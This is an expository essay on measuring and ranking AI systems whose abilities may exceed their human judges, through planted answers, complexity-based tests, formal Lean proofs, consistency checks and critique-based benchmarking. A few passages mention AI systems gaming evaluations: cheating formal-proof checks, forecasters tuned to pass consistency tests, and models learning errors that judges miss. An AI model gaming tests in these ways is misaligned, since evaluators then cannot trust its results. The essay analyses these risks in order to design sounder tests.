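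### When a better answer counts as a mistake

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that systems may become far better than the best people at many tasks without anyone noticing, because testers usually rely on people for the correct answers. He imagines someone in 1970 who tests chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked for decades, but by the late 1990s the grandmasters would have started to mark down moves that win games, and a decade later their grades would have meant nothing.

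Chess programmers avoided this problem by letting the programs play each other, but that isn't possible in Manheim's medical cases. Suppose doctors examine 1,000 scans and find cancer in 50, and ten other patients have tumours that no human can see yet. Scored against the doctors' labels, a system that finds all 60 cancers makes ten errors, while a system that copies the doctors makes none. Checking the same patients a year later, when the ten tumours have grown, would show that the first system made no mistakes and the second missed ten cancers, but Manheim thinks such a check is unlikely.

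The doctors' labels serve the same purpose here as the panel's predictions did with text, and after a year, what has happened to the patients can replace them. A hospital that kept its records could automate this, but it would still need a way to distinguish a tumour that was invisible on the day of the scan from one that began later.

Even with a sound measure, a test can't rank two systems if it never puts them in conditions where they differ. Self-driving cars, for example, can be compared by counting accidents, so nobody has to judge good driving by eye. Manheim says the cars already have fewer accidents than people do. But testers keep them to the speed limit, so if one system could drive safely at twice that speed and another couldn't, their accident records wouldn't show it.

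Treatment is the hardest of his cases. A system might recommend a drug that doctors believe would harm the patient but that would in fact work better than anything they would prescribe. The doctors would reject the advice and the patient would never take the drug, so the records would contain no outcome that could show the system was right.

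## Problems whose answers are planted or easy to check

Events can't settle some questions, such as what a drug would have done for a patient who never took it. But a tester doesn't need events when she builds a problem from an answer she already knows, called a planted answer. For example, she can multiply the primes 101 and 103 and ask two systems to factor the product, 10,403.

She can do the same with numbers she could not factor herself. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the method taught in schools takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop does almost instantly. Recovering the primes by trial division could take around 10^300 divisions, and no published method is practical on an ordinary computer. So she sends both systems longer and longer products, and her program checks their answers by multiplying the factors they return. The system that can factor longer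 numbers is better at factoring, and her program can identify it using only multiplication.

Planting the answer isn't strictly necessary with factoring, because anyone can check the factors. It only guarantees that a solution exists. For some other problems, nobody could mark the answers without planting. The mathematician Warren D. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)*, gives the example of deciding whether two tangled loops are the same knot. The test-maker can take one loop, move it about without cutting it, and send the systems the coordinates of the old and new shapes. A system replies only yes or no, which contains nothing to check, but the test-maker knows the answer is yes because she made the second shape from the first.

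### Smith's definition of intelligence

Smith defines intelligence as success on problems like these. His definition relies on NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A check is quick if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. If a problem is n = 100 symbols long, a checker that takes n³ steps needs a million, while a search through 2^n possibilities needs more than 10^30. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

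A test, as Smith defines it, consists of two programs that deal with the system under test.

1. A problem generator uses random bits to produce a problem, together with secret data about it, such as a planted answer.
2. The system sees the problem but not the secret data, and sends back an answer. It may try several and see how each one scores, but only the last one counts.
3. A solution checker reads the problem, the secret data and the answer, and gives a score of zero or more.

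The cycle repeats for as long as the test lasts, and both programs must run in polynomial time. The system with the higher total at a given time is more intelligent by that test at that time. Smith calls one system more intelligent than another without qualification if, in the long run, it does at least as well on every test and better on some. If each system does better on different tests, Smith does not rank them, and neither would Wang.

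Nobody tells the system what the problems are about. Problems and answers are strings of bits in no particular language, and the system has to work out from the scores what counts as a good answer.

One of Smith's examples is Rubik's cube. The generator scrambles a solved cube with D random moves, and a system that solves it in M moves scores 12D/(1 + M), rounded up. If D is 10, the tester could reverse the ten moves and score 11, but a system that finds a seven-move solution scores 15. The planted answer therefore doesn't cap the scores, and the test can rank two systems that both find shorter solutions than the tester's.

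### Why Smith stops at NP

Many problems that people work on, such as designing flood protection for a city or composing a good tune, aren't obviously in NP. Smith leaves these out mainly because it isn't clear how a program could score the answers. In a shorter version of the paper, *Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)* (2006), he adds that a tester must be able to justify her scores to a sceptic, which she can't do unless the answers are quick to verify.

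Many IQ questions fail this requirement. The sequence 1, 3, 7, 13 could continue with 21, if the nth number is n² − n + 1, or with 19, if the rule is to take every other prime and count 1 as a prime. Smith claims to have justifications for eleven others. A test-maker who accepts only one answer rewards people who think the way she does. But if a short program generated the sequence, the right answer is that program's next output, and a system that sees enough terms can in principle work out the program.

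Smith also considered having the systems mark each other's work on problems outside NP. He rejected this because weak systems with the same blind spots might all give each other high marks. He prefers criteria that are fixed in advance and that a program can check. In a test of this kind, the engineer can't ask whether her alloy will crack, because a yes or no gives the program nothing to check. She could ask for the recipe of an alloy that costs less than a set price and survives the cold in a particular simulation. Her program could then mark the answers, but the ranking would only be as good as the simulation.

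Smith sees no such criteria for tunes or for understanding human language, so he excludes both. He thinks the remaining problems are more than enough. A system able to solve every problem in NP could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture connected with prime numbers, if one of at most 500 pages exists.

### What the definition assumes

A class of problems can contain very hard cases while most of the cases a tester generates are easy. The product 10,403 is an example. It is one less than 102², so it equals (102 − 1)(102 + 1), and anyone who notices this has the factors without any trial division. The same trick works for any two primes that differ by 2, even if they have hundreds of digits. A tester who always planted such pairs would believe she was setting very hard problems, when in fact she was testing whether a system knew one trick. (Smith's own example in the shorter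 paper, 9,797, has the same weakness, since it is 99² − 2².)

The test therefore assumes that the problems its generator picks are hard on average. Complexity theorists have found problems that are as hard on average as any an efficient generator could produce from NP. Smith advises against using only these, because two systems of quite different ability might both fail at almost all of them. He concludes that no single fixed generator is adequate for testing intelligence.

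Planted answers can also be too hard for any system to find. Smith describes a generator that tosses N new coins in round N and gives a point for naming the whole sequence. The checker has the answer, but the problem contains no information about it, so a system can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, which means no system can expect more than one point in total, however long the test lasts.

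Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Smith relies on the common belief that nobody can break ciphers like AES, a standard encryption method, much faster than by trying every key. A judge who only wants to rank two systems does not need a proof, because if both solve every problem, she can make the problems longer until one system starts to fail. She must also control for computing power. If both systems use trial division and one runs on hardware a hundred times faster, it can factor numbers whose prime factors are two digits longer in the same time, without being more intelligent.

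Smith's definition also assumes that skill at these problems is general, which has some mathematical support. A program can quickly translate any problem in NP into any of the problems called NP-complete, so a quick method for one NP-complete problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. But this only helps a system that can solve every case of an NP-complete problem, and real systems are good at some cases and bad at others. A program written to factor numbers may beat every rival at factoring and still be unable to solve a maze.

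Smith also argues for generality by proving that a single program could, in the long run, do about as well as any competitor on every test. It would try out all possible programs and switch to whichever would have scored best so far. He grants that the obvious versions are useless in practice because the time they need grows exponentially with the length of the competitor's program. So the theorem gives little reason to expect that, of two systems somebody could test today, the one better at factoring will also be better at mazes, and the tester has to try both tasks. Smith suggested an annual contest in which different people would contribute the tests.

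### Sequences from short programs

Smith gets rid of ambiguous sequences by preferring the shortest program that fits. The length of that program is the sequence's algorithmic complexity, and no program can compute it for every sequence. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Adding a few instructions would produce a program of perhaps 11,000 bits that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But an 11,000-bit program would then print that string, so its complexity couldn't exceed a million bits.

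To find the shortest program that prints a sequence, a tester can run every program shorter than the best one she has. But some will still be running when she gives up, and no general method can determine whether they would ever have printed the sequence.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, describe a popular substitute that the computer scientist Leonid Levin devised. It charges a program for its running time as well as its length:

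Kt(x) is the smallest value, over all programs p that print x, of the length of p in bits plus log₂ of the number of steps p takes.

A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 (2^10) steps has a value of 20 + 10 = 30. A 12-bit program that takes 2^25 steps, about 34 million, has a value of 12 + 25 = 37, so the longer program has the better, lower value. A tester can compute Kt, the lowest value, because the search is finite. Once she has found a program with a value of 30, she can rule out any program that is longer than 30 bits or takes more than 2^30 steps.

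The C-test, from the late 1990s, uses this measure to grade letter sequences by difficulty. One sequence of complexity 9 starts a, d, g, j, and the next letter is m. One of complexity 12 starts a, a, z, c, y, e, x, and the next letter is g, because two sequences alternate, one running backwards from a and the other skipping every second letter. The test-makers kept only sequences where no other explanation was close in complexity to the shortest one, which reduces but does not remove the ambiguity Smith complained about. People's C-test scores correlated closely with their scores on an ordinary IQ test.

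### A 960-line program with a near-average IQ

A correlation found in people may not hold for machines. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average. The program looked for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify the question type, then tried a few standard patterns, including the Fibonacci series. For word puzzles, it searched a list of words.

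The program couldn't handle most of the common types of question. For multiple-choice questions it couldn't read, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score from guessing. They also rewrote most of the questions by hand. For example, one puzzle asks for two letters that complete the first word and begin the second in "wi..nt", and they entered it as "2-wi-nt". (Both "re" and "se" work, so this is another question with more than one right answer.) The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It did well on tests with many number patterns and badly on those that relied on language and general knowledge.

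Sanghi and Dowe suggest that IQ tests are comparatively easy for computers because giving one takes little intelligence. The examiner has a list of questions with known answers, whereas the judge in Turing's imitation game can follow up on what the machine has just said. Sanghi and Dowe add that, other things being equal, a more intelligent examiner can set a harder test. This does not establish the circularity objection, because the program would have got the same score if a genius had read out the same questions, and even a dull examiner would have exposed it with one unfamiliar type of question.

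The answer key worked as intended. But people who are good at number sequences tend to be good at other things too, and the program was not. A tester can check that a system solved a problem, but still needs some other reason to think that the problem takes intelligence. Smith's rule that the system must never learn how the generator works would have helped, because Sanghi and Dowe wrote their program after studying the usual types of IQ question.

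### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took the program as confirmation that C-tests might capture only a part of intelligence. Their own test puts a system in a series of small artificial environments, where it acts and receives rewards. In their example, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana if it presses the matching one of three buttons. Pressing at random earns a banana a third of the time, while a chimpanzee that has worked out the rule earns one every time.

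Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed scoring a system by its rewards across all computable environments, weighting each environment by 2 to the power of minus its algorithmic complexity. An environment ten bits more complex therefore counts about a thousandth as much. Two systems that both master the simple environments would get almost identical scores, even if they differed greatly on the complex ones.

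Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test gives complex environments more weight, measures that complexity with a computable substitute for algorithmic complexity, and adapts the choice of environments to the system's level. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop whenever she likes and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. They intend it for animals, people and machines of any speed.

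Adapting the test avoids wasting time on environments where both systems would succeed or both would fail. But if the two systems differ in level, they will face different environments, and the tester can compare their scores only if she has measured the environments' complexity correctly. Her choice of programming language affects those measurements, particularly for the short environments a practical test is likely to use.

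### SuperARC

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues published the SuperARC test in *Nature Communications* in 2026. To estimate the complexity of very short strings, they run an enormous number of tiny programs and count how often each string comes out. They treat a string as simple if many programs print it. They cut longer strings into blocks, look up the complexity of each distinct block, and add the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. If a string repeats a 20-bit block four times, its estimated complexity is 20 + log₂ 4, or 22 bits, rather than 80. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of block size can change which of two sequences is rated more complex, and that the method may miss patterns that span blocks.

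In their main test, they gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the correct answers into three kinds. Some just printed the sequence, some listed the positions of the 1s, and the rest used a genuine formula. The score is

φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁ is the share of answers with a genuine formula, ρ₂ the share that list positions and ρ₃ the share that print the sequence. Each δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the answers compress the sequences more. The table gives some of the results.

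| System | Its answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | All genuine formulas | 1.000 |
| GPT-4.5 | All lists of positions | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% genuine formulas, 14% lists of positions, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | All printed copies | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | All wrong | 0.000 |

Fifteen of the 28 language models scored zero, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5. The models did much better on sequences of whole numbers than on sequences of bits. The researchers attribute this to the models having memorised well-known sequences, and they recommend using only binary ones.

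In another task, time-series forecasting models had to predict the last digit of binary sequences that follow a hidden rule. The best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70 per cent of the time, while two others barely reached 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer language models often get worse at abstraction while improving on ordinary benchmarks. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in a King's College London press release about an earlier version of the study, *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), took the results as a sign that these models are not moving towards real intelligence.

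The scores are weak evidence for either claim. A model that merely copied each sequence would have scored about 0.008, so GPT-5.2, which scored zero, did worse than it would have by repeating the question. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o mini can copy a short string of bits and GPT-5.2 can't. More probably, the newer models attempted real formulas and got them wrong, which scores lower than copying, or the wording of the task or the marking of the answers caused their low scores.

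Printing the string may also be the best available answer in many cases, since most short strings have no description shorter than themselves. The perfect score in the top row needs even more caution, because it belongs to the method that supplies the measure of complexity. The researchers say this method would get full marks by design, and they group it with AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that nobody can build. No independent system came near that score, so the test doesn't show what a good but imperfect performance would look like.

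A simpler version would avoid most of this. The tester runs the program each system submits, checks that both print the sequence, and ranks the shorter one higher. She can tell which system came closer to the shortest possible program without knowing that program's length, just as she could compare two predictors without knowing the entropy of English. She would need the length only to measure how far each system is from the best possible result.

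### Questions nobody has answered

Somebody already has the answer to any planted problem, and that answer may reach the systems being tested. A test-maker can avoid this risk by asking questions that nobody has answered, as long as a program can check whether an answer is correct.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) presents this as one of four ways forward. Older benchmarks were text-only, took an expert at most a few hours, were easy to grade, and covered tasks that human experts did better than machines. According to the essay, this combination no longer works, and new benchmarks must give up at least one of these features.

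Using longer tasks or tasks that aren't purely text only postpones the problem. When Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the instructions first uses each part, the best models scored around 40 per cent, but a person still had to know the right steps. If the answers aren't easy to grade, the test needs a human judge again. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges marked the AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. A tester who knows less than the systems should therefore drop the requirement that people outperform the systems, and keep the tasks easy to grade.

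Epoch AI did this first with a set of open mathematical problems that ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, which a program can check. Mathematicians also grade how significant each problem is (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*, 2026). But most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object. Epoch also estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems in its set can't be solved in the required form because the object doesn't exist. It had to write a separate checker for each problem, and in July 2026 it withdrew two problems whose checkers were too unreliable at recognising correct solutions.

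### How formal proof changes the marking

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduced a problem set that avoids these difficulties by requiring formal proofs. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and difficult. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a system must prove the conjecture or, if it is false, its negation.

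A tester can check a Lean proof without following it, trusting the system that wrote it, or knowing whether the conjecture is likely to be true. The proof spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. Another program, called Comparator, then guards against cheating. It compiles the submission in isolation and confirms that the theorem is identical to the official conjecture, including the definitions it depends on. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so a system can't assume the result as an axiom. Finally, it runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

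Somebody still has to know enough mathematics to write the question. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten other results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026, noted that a mathematician must confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. Contributors to a public library had already written 50 of the 68 statements, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which an AI system had drafted. It is easy to write a statement that doesn't match. In an earlier project, a program disproved an Erdős conjecture under one meaning of the "density" of a set and proved it under another, while a third version is still open. But checking that a statement matches the problem is far easier than proving it, and the tester has to do it only once for all the systems she compares.

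When systems must write formal proofs, the ranking reflects their skill at formalising as well as at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof that an OpenAI model produced for another Erdős problem. The Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relies on a deep theorem that Lean's library didn't contain. A system could find a brilliant argument and run out of money while formalising it.

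A project called First Proof accepts ordinary written proofs instead. Its problems come from mathematicians who had solved them but had not published the solutions, so each problem's answer and difficulty are known. In its second round, 30 referees had to read 39 submissions from four systems, and they would have to do the same for every new system.

### Why two solved problems rank systems poorly

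Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

This result doesn't show how the other four models compare with each other, since they all scored zero. It is also weaker evidence for Astra's lead than it looks. Astra and Fable 5.1 got different results on only two problems, both of which Astra solved. If the models were equally good, each would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems, so Astra would have solved both one time in four. That chance would fall to about 3 per cent if there were five such problems and Astra solved them all.

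The score also depended on the spending limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch tracked the run's cost using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. The run therefore went on longer than the limit should have allowed, and Astra solved a third problem at a true cost of 405 dollars. Epoch didn't count that solution, but with a limit of 500 dollars the score would have been three.

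Erdős posed that third problem in 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that it need not be.

Further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, give a better idea of how much luck was involved. Astra solved one of its two original problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so those successes weren't flukes. It solved five of the 68 problems at least once, but two of those five in only one of three attempts. If a system has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem, two copies given one attempt each will get different results four times in nine, which a tester could easily mistake for a difference in ability.

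More attempts would reduce this noise, but they are expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none of them.

A stronger system would solve more problems, which would make the set more informative. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by someone by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. But later models may learn published solutions in training. Epoch's remedy is to drop any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. For a model trained after October, that leaves 51 problems. These are likely to be harder, so more systems will tie at zero.

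The set is also more informative about some kinds of mathematics than others. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might conceivably solve all seven. Three of the 68 conjectures give incompatible answers to the same question, so a proof of one would disprove the other two.

A tester needs fewer problems to tell systems apart if each problem allows for better and worse answers, which is one reason Epoch AI recommends optimisation tasks. The AlgoTune benchmark, for example, measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. If one system makes a program run three times as fast and another makes it run five times as fast, the tester can rank them by timing the two versions, even if no human programmer could have matched either.

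## Judges weaker than the systems they compare

A program can compare the speed of two numerical routines by timing them, or check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, but many questions can't be checked this way. Suppose an engineer can't work out whether her alloy will crack, can't recognise the right answer when a system gives it, and can't wait for an experiment. She can still find some errors by comparing a system's answers with one another, and a rival system may be able to point out others.

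### Catching a system in a contradiction

When the two systems contradict each other about the alloy, the engineer can't tell which is wrong. A contradiction between two answers from the same system is more useful, because she knows which system made the mistake. She can ask system A for the probability that the bar will crack and, in a separate conversation, for the probability that it won't. If A gives 70 per cent and 50 per cent, at least one answer is wrong, because the two have to add up to 100 per cent.

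In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed tests that use related questions whose right answers must fit together in a known way, whatever those answers are. They tried the tests on chess programs, which play far better than any person. Anyone can see which program wins a game, but people can't judge whether a program has valued a single position correctly.

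Their main subject was Leela Chess Zero, a program that gives each position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). A beginner can follow the reasoning behind two of the checks. One uses positions where the player has only one legal move. Making that move can't change how the game should end, so the position should have the same value for the player before and after it. The other uses positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or mirroring the board shouldn't change the value of these positions, because only pawns have to move in a particular direction.

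The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's two values differed by more than a certain amount.

| Change that should not affect the value | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning or mirroring the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
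| Swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some exposed blunders. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning, then 0 per cent after Black played the move Leela had recommended. The move let White force checkmate. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many failures of the board-turning check when they used a program to search for them instead of picking positions at random.

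A tester could rank two systems by how often each gives inconsistent answers. Fluri and colleagues found that when the chess program Leela searched eight times as many positions per evaluation, which makes it a stronger player, its inconsistencies fell to between a third and a seventh of their former number. But they also tested Stockfish, another very strong program, and concluded that among programs of different designs, the more consistent one isn't necessarily the stronger player.

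They ran similar checks on two language models' forecasts of events in 2025 or later. One check used 175 pairs of questions in which one question was the negation of the other, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. The sum was off by more than 0.2 in 52.6 per cent of pairs for GPT-3.5 and 10.9 per cent for GPT-4. GPT-4 was also inconsistent less often when the same question was reworded (12.5 per cent against 30.8) and when the quantity being forecast could only move one way over time, like a world record (16.0 against 42.0). These checks put the newer model ahead years before anyone could know the outcomes.

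### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Suppose system A gives the bar a 90 per cent chance of cracking and a 10 per cent chance of holding, while system B gives the reverse. Both pass the negation check, but at most one of them is a good guide to what the bar will do. Fluri and colleagues warn that failing to find a bug does not mean there are no bugs. A chess program that called every position a draw would be useless, but it would pass all four checks in the table.

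The engineer also has to be sure that the rule behind a check is true. The negation check requires only logic. But if she penalised a system whenever it gave a metal a lower chance of cracking at a lower temperature, she would be relying on her own knowledge of metallurgy. If that rule were wrong for some alloy, a system that answered correctly would lose points.

Researchers can measure whether consistency goes with accuracy by using questions that have since resolved. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this with ten checks and a range of language models. It treats each forecast as a price at which the forecaster must trade. A forecaster that gives "crack" and "hold" 60 per cent each would pay 60 cents for a bet on each that returns one dollar if it wins. A trader who sold it both bets would collect 1.20 dollars and pay out one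 dollar whatever happened, for a certain profit of 20 cents. The paper's market is more elaborate, but it also measures inconsistency by the size of the certain profit.

On questions from forecasting websites, a model's inconsistency on one check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with its Brier score (lower is better), so the more consistent models tended to forecast better. On questions the researchers generated from news articles, the correlation for the negation check was −0.36, so the more consistent models tended to forecast worse. Combining all ten checks gave correlations between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency. Paleka and colleagues note that they tested few forecasters, and that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Still, scores on a general-knowledge exam had a weaker correlation with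 forecasting, 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions.

This would stop working if developers designed forecasters to pass the checks. A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes seven of the ten. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions and adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. This improved its consistency on the checks they had adjusted it for, but did not reliably improve its consistency on the others or its accuracy.

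Later work also suggests that passing consistency checks is weak evidence of which system knows more. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast cut its violations of one rule about joint events by 75 per cent but increased its violations of the negation rule by 46 per cent. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models did extremely well on two simple checks, one of which was that bitcoin can't be more likely to end the year above $220,000 than above $200,000. Easy checks like these no longer separate good systems. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) aims to make related forecasts consistent without making them less accurate. If any developer can add such a correction, passing the checks will be even weaker evidence.

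### Ruling on one alleged error at a time

A judge who can't check a fifty-page proof may be able to check one line of it if somebody points to the line and explains what is wrong there. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this idea, called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. Language models write the questions, answer them and look for errors, and the judge rules only on specific claims of error. Each round has an examiner, which the researchers call the benchmarker, and an answerer.

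1. The examiner writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. The answerer may object that the question is ill-posed or that the examiner's answer is wrong. If the judge upholds the objection, the question doesn't count. This stops an examiner from winning with impossible questions.
3. The answerer submits an answer. If it gives up, the examiner wins.
4. The examiner either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or claims that it contains a specific error. A claim has to come with something the judge can check, such as a counterexample to one step.
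5. The two models may debate the claim for up to five turns each.
6. Models that took no part in the round vote on the claim. If they all agree, their verdict stands, and otherwise a human expert decides. The examiner wins if the claim succeeds, and the answerer wins if it fails. If the expert can't decide, the round doesn't count.

An answer therefore counts as correct if no critic has convinced the judge that it contains an error. An examiner can also win by showing that an answer leaves out steps the judge needs to check it.

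In one round, the answerer gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm, which has a different formula. The examiner pointed this out and the answerer conceded. Checking this criticism requires only the two definitions, whereas answering the whole question requires a course in functional analysis. Five of the six judging models upheld the criticism. GPT-3.5 voted to reject it, although it described the criticism as valid in its explanation.

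Marro and colleagues ran the test with eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model had up to five attempts to write one valid question in each area. GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight areas, while the four strongest models succeeded in all 44. That left 1,897 rounds to rate.

### Computing the ratings

Counting wins would be unfair, because the models don't all answer the same questions. No model answers its own, so the model that writes the hardest questions gets to skip them. Marro and colleagues deal with this by estimating the strength of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. If an answerer has strength β and a question has difficulty d, the probability that the answerer wins is

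1 / (1 + e^−(β − d)).

An answerer of strength 2 has a 73 per cent chance on a question of difficulty 1, and an answerer of strength 1 has a 50 per cent chance. The difficulty d is how hard the examiner's questions usually are, plus or minus how much harder or easier this one is. A program then fits the strengths and difficulties to all the wins and losses, with a penalty for extreme values so that one lucky result can't produce an enormous rating.

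A question's difficulty is estimated from how models do on it, so nobody has to set it in advance. If strong models keep failing a question, its estimated difficulty rises, and a model that gets it right gains more. The examiners get a rating too, but Marro and colleagues warn against reading much into it, since a model that writes harder questions isn't necessarily a better model.

Ratings computed from some of the questions correctly predicted the winner in 92 per cent of rounds on the remaining questions. Always guessing the more common result would have been correct in 65 per cent. The researchers compared the answerers' ratings with their scores on problems from three human mathematics competitions. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and averages 0 for unrelated lists, was 0.85 for AIME 2025, 0.83 for BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 for HMMT February 2025.

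Those correlations are less impressive than they look because the eight models fall into two distinct groups of four. On all three competitions, every model in the stronger group scored above 80 per cent and every model in the weaker group scored below 30. A test that separated the groups but put the models within each group in random order would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. So the correlations show that the protocol can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but give little evidence that it can rank two strong models correctly, which the engineer needs if her systems are close.

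### Replacing the experts with GPT-3.5

To test whether a much weaker judge would change the ranking, Marro and colleagues then replaced the human experts with each of the eight models in turn and recomputed the ratings. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the order of the answerers didn't change. With GPT-4o, two neighbours swapped places, for a rank correlation of 0.976. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), their summary of the same work, concludes that if GPT-3.5 can correctly benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

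The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the experts made few of the decisions. The judging models settled most disputes unanimously, and the experts ruled on only 44 claims about answers and 17 about questions. Even if GPT-3.5 had reversed all 44 of the experts' rulings on answers, only 2 per cent of the 1,897 results would have changed.

The weak judges also saw few false claims of error. The judging models unanimously upheld 566 claims and unanimously rejected only 10, so a judge that upheld every claim without reading it would have matched 98 per cent of those verdicts. The judging models also had instructions to treat a concession as confirmation that the critic was right. In the round about the two norms, a judge could have reached the correct verdict just by noticing that the answerer had conceded. Judging would be harder if the answerer never conceded.

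Weak judges do much worse in some other set-ups. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judging models are to 12 kinds of bias, such as favouring longer answers. GPT-3.5 had an overall bias score of 35.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 10.2, where lower is better. For bias from an answer's position, the scores were 52.8 and 9.6. Asking a judge about one specific error may avoid some of these problems, because style and length are less relevant to the question, but Marro and colleagues have shown this only for mathematics and within their own protocol.

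A more basic limitation is that a wrong answer counts as correct if the examiner misses the error. Only the examiner looks for errors in an answer, and the examiners accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers they received. A system can therefore score well either by making few errors or by making errors that are hard to spot. If examiners find eight of system A's ten errors but only five of system B's fifteen, B scores higher.

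The test can also penalize a correct answer when the critics and judges share a mistake. If they all believe a false theorem, for example, the examiner will accuse the one system that rejects it, and the judges will uphold the accusation. Marro and colleagues accept that their notion of correctness depends on who the critics and judges are, and that systems might learn to make errors that a judge with limited time would miss.

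The engineer could use the protocol to compare her systems' calculations. If A multiplies 40 by 3 and gets 130, B can point to the line and she can check it. But a system may make a mistake in its calculation and still be right that the alloy will crack. In mathematics the goal is usually a proof, so it is fair to mark an answer wrong for a bad step. If she judged the alloy answers the same way, she would be ranking the systems by their arguments, and the system that argues better may predict less accurately.

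### What many unreliable verdicts add up to

A judge who is sometimes wrong can still rank two systems. Suppose the engineer compares their answers to many questions, and each time she has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the better system's answer. If her errors are independent, the better system is likely to get most of her votes.

| Number of questions | Chance that the better system wins the majority |
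|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

If a judge independently picks the better system on each question 60% of the time, then over 101 questions she will give it 60.6 votes on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The better system needs 51 votes to win, so it loses only if its total falls more than two standard deviations below the average. A judge who does only slightly better than chance on each question can therefore rank two systems that both know far more than she does.

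The engineer will vote for the better system less than 60 per cent of the time, because that system sometimes gives the worse answer. Suppose A, the better system, is right on 70 per cent of the questions where the systems disagree, and the engineer identifies the right answer 60 per cent of the time. She votes for A when A is right and she sees it (0.7 × 0.6), and when A is wrong and she misses it (0.3 × 0.4), which adds up to 54 per cent. Over 101 questions, A now wins the majority with a probability of only about 79 per cent, and she needs roughly 650 questions to bring that back to 98 per cent.

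The independence of her errors matters even more. Suppose all her verdicts depend on one belief about metals, which has a 60 per cent chance of being true, so she gets every question right if it is true and every question wrong if it is false. She still has a 60 per cent chance of being right on any one question, but asking more questions does not raise her chance of picking the better system above 60 per cent. Real judges make some errors that cancel out and some that don't.

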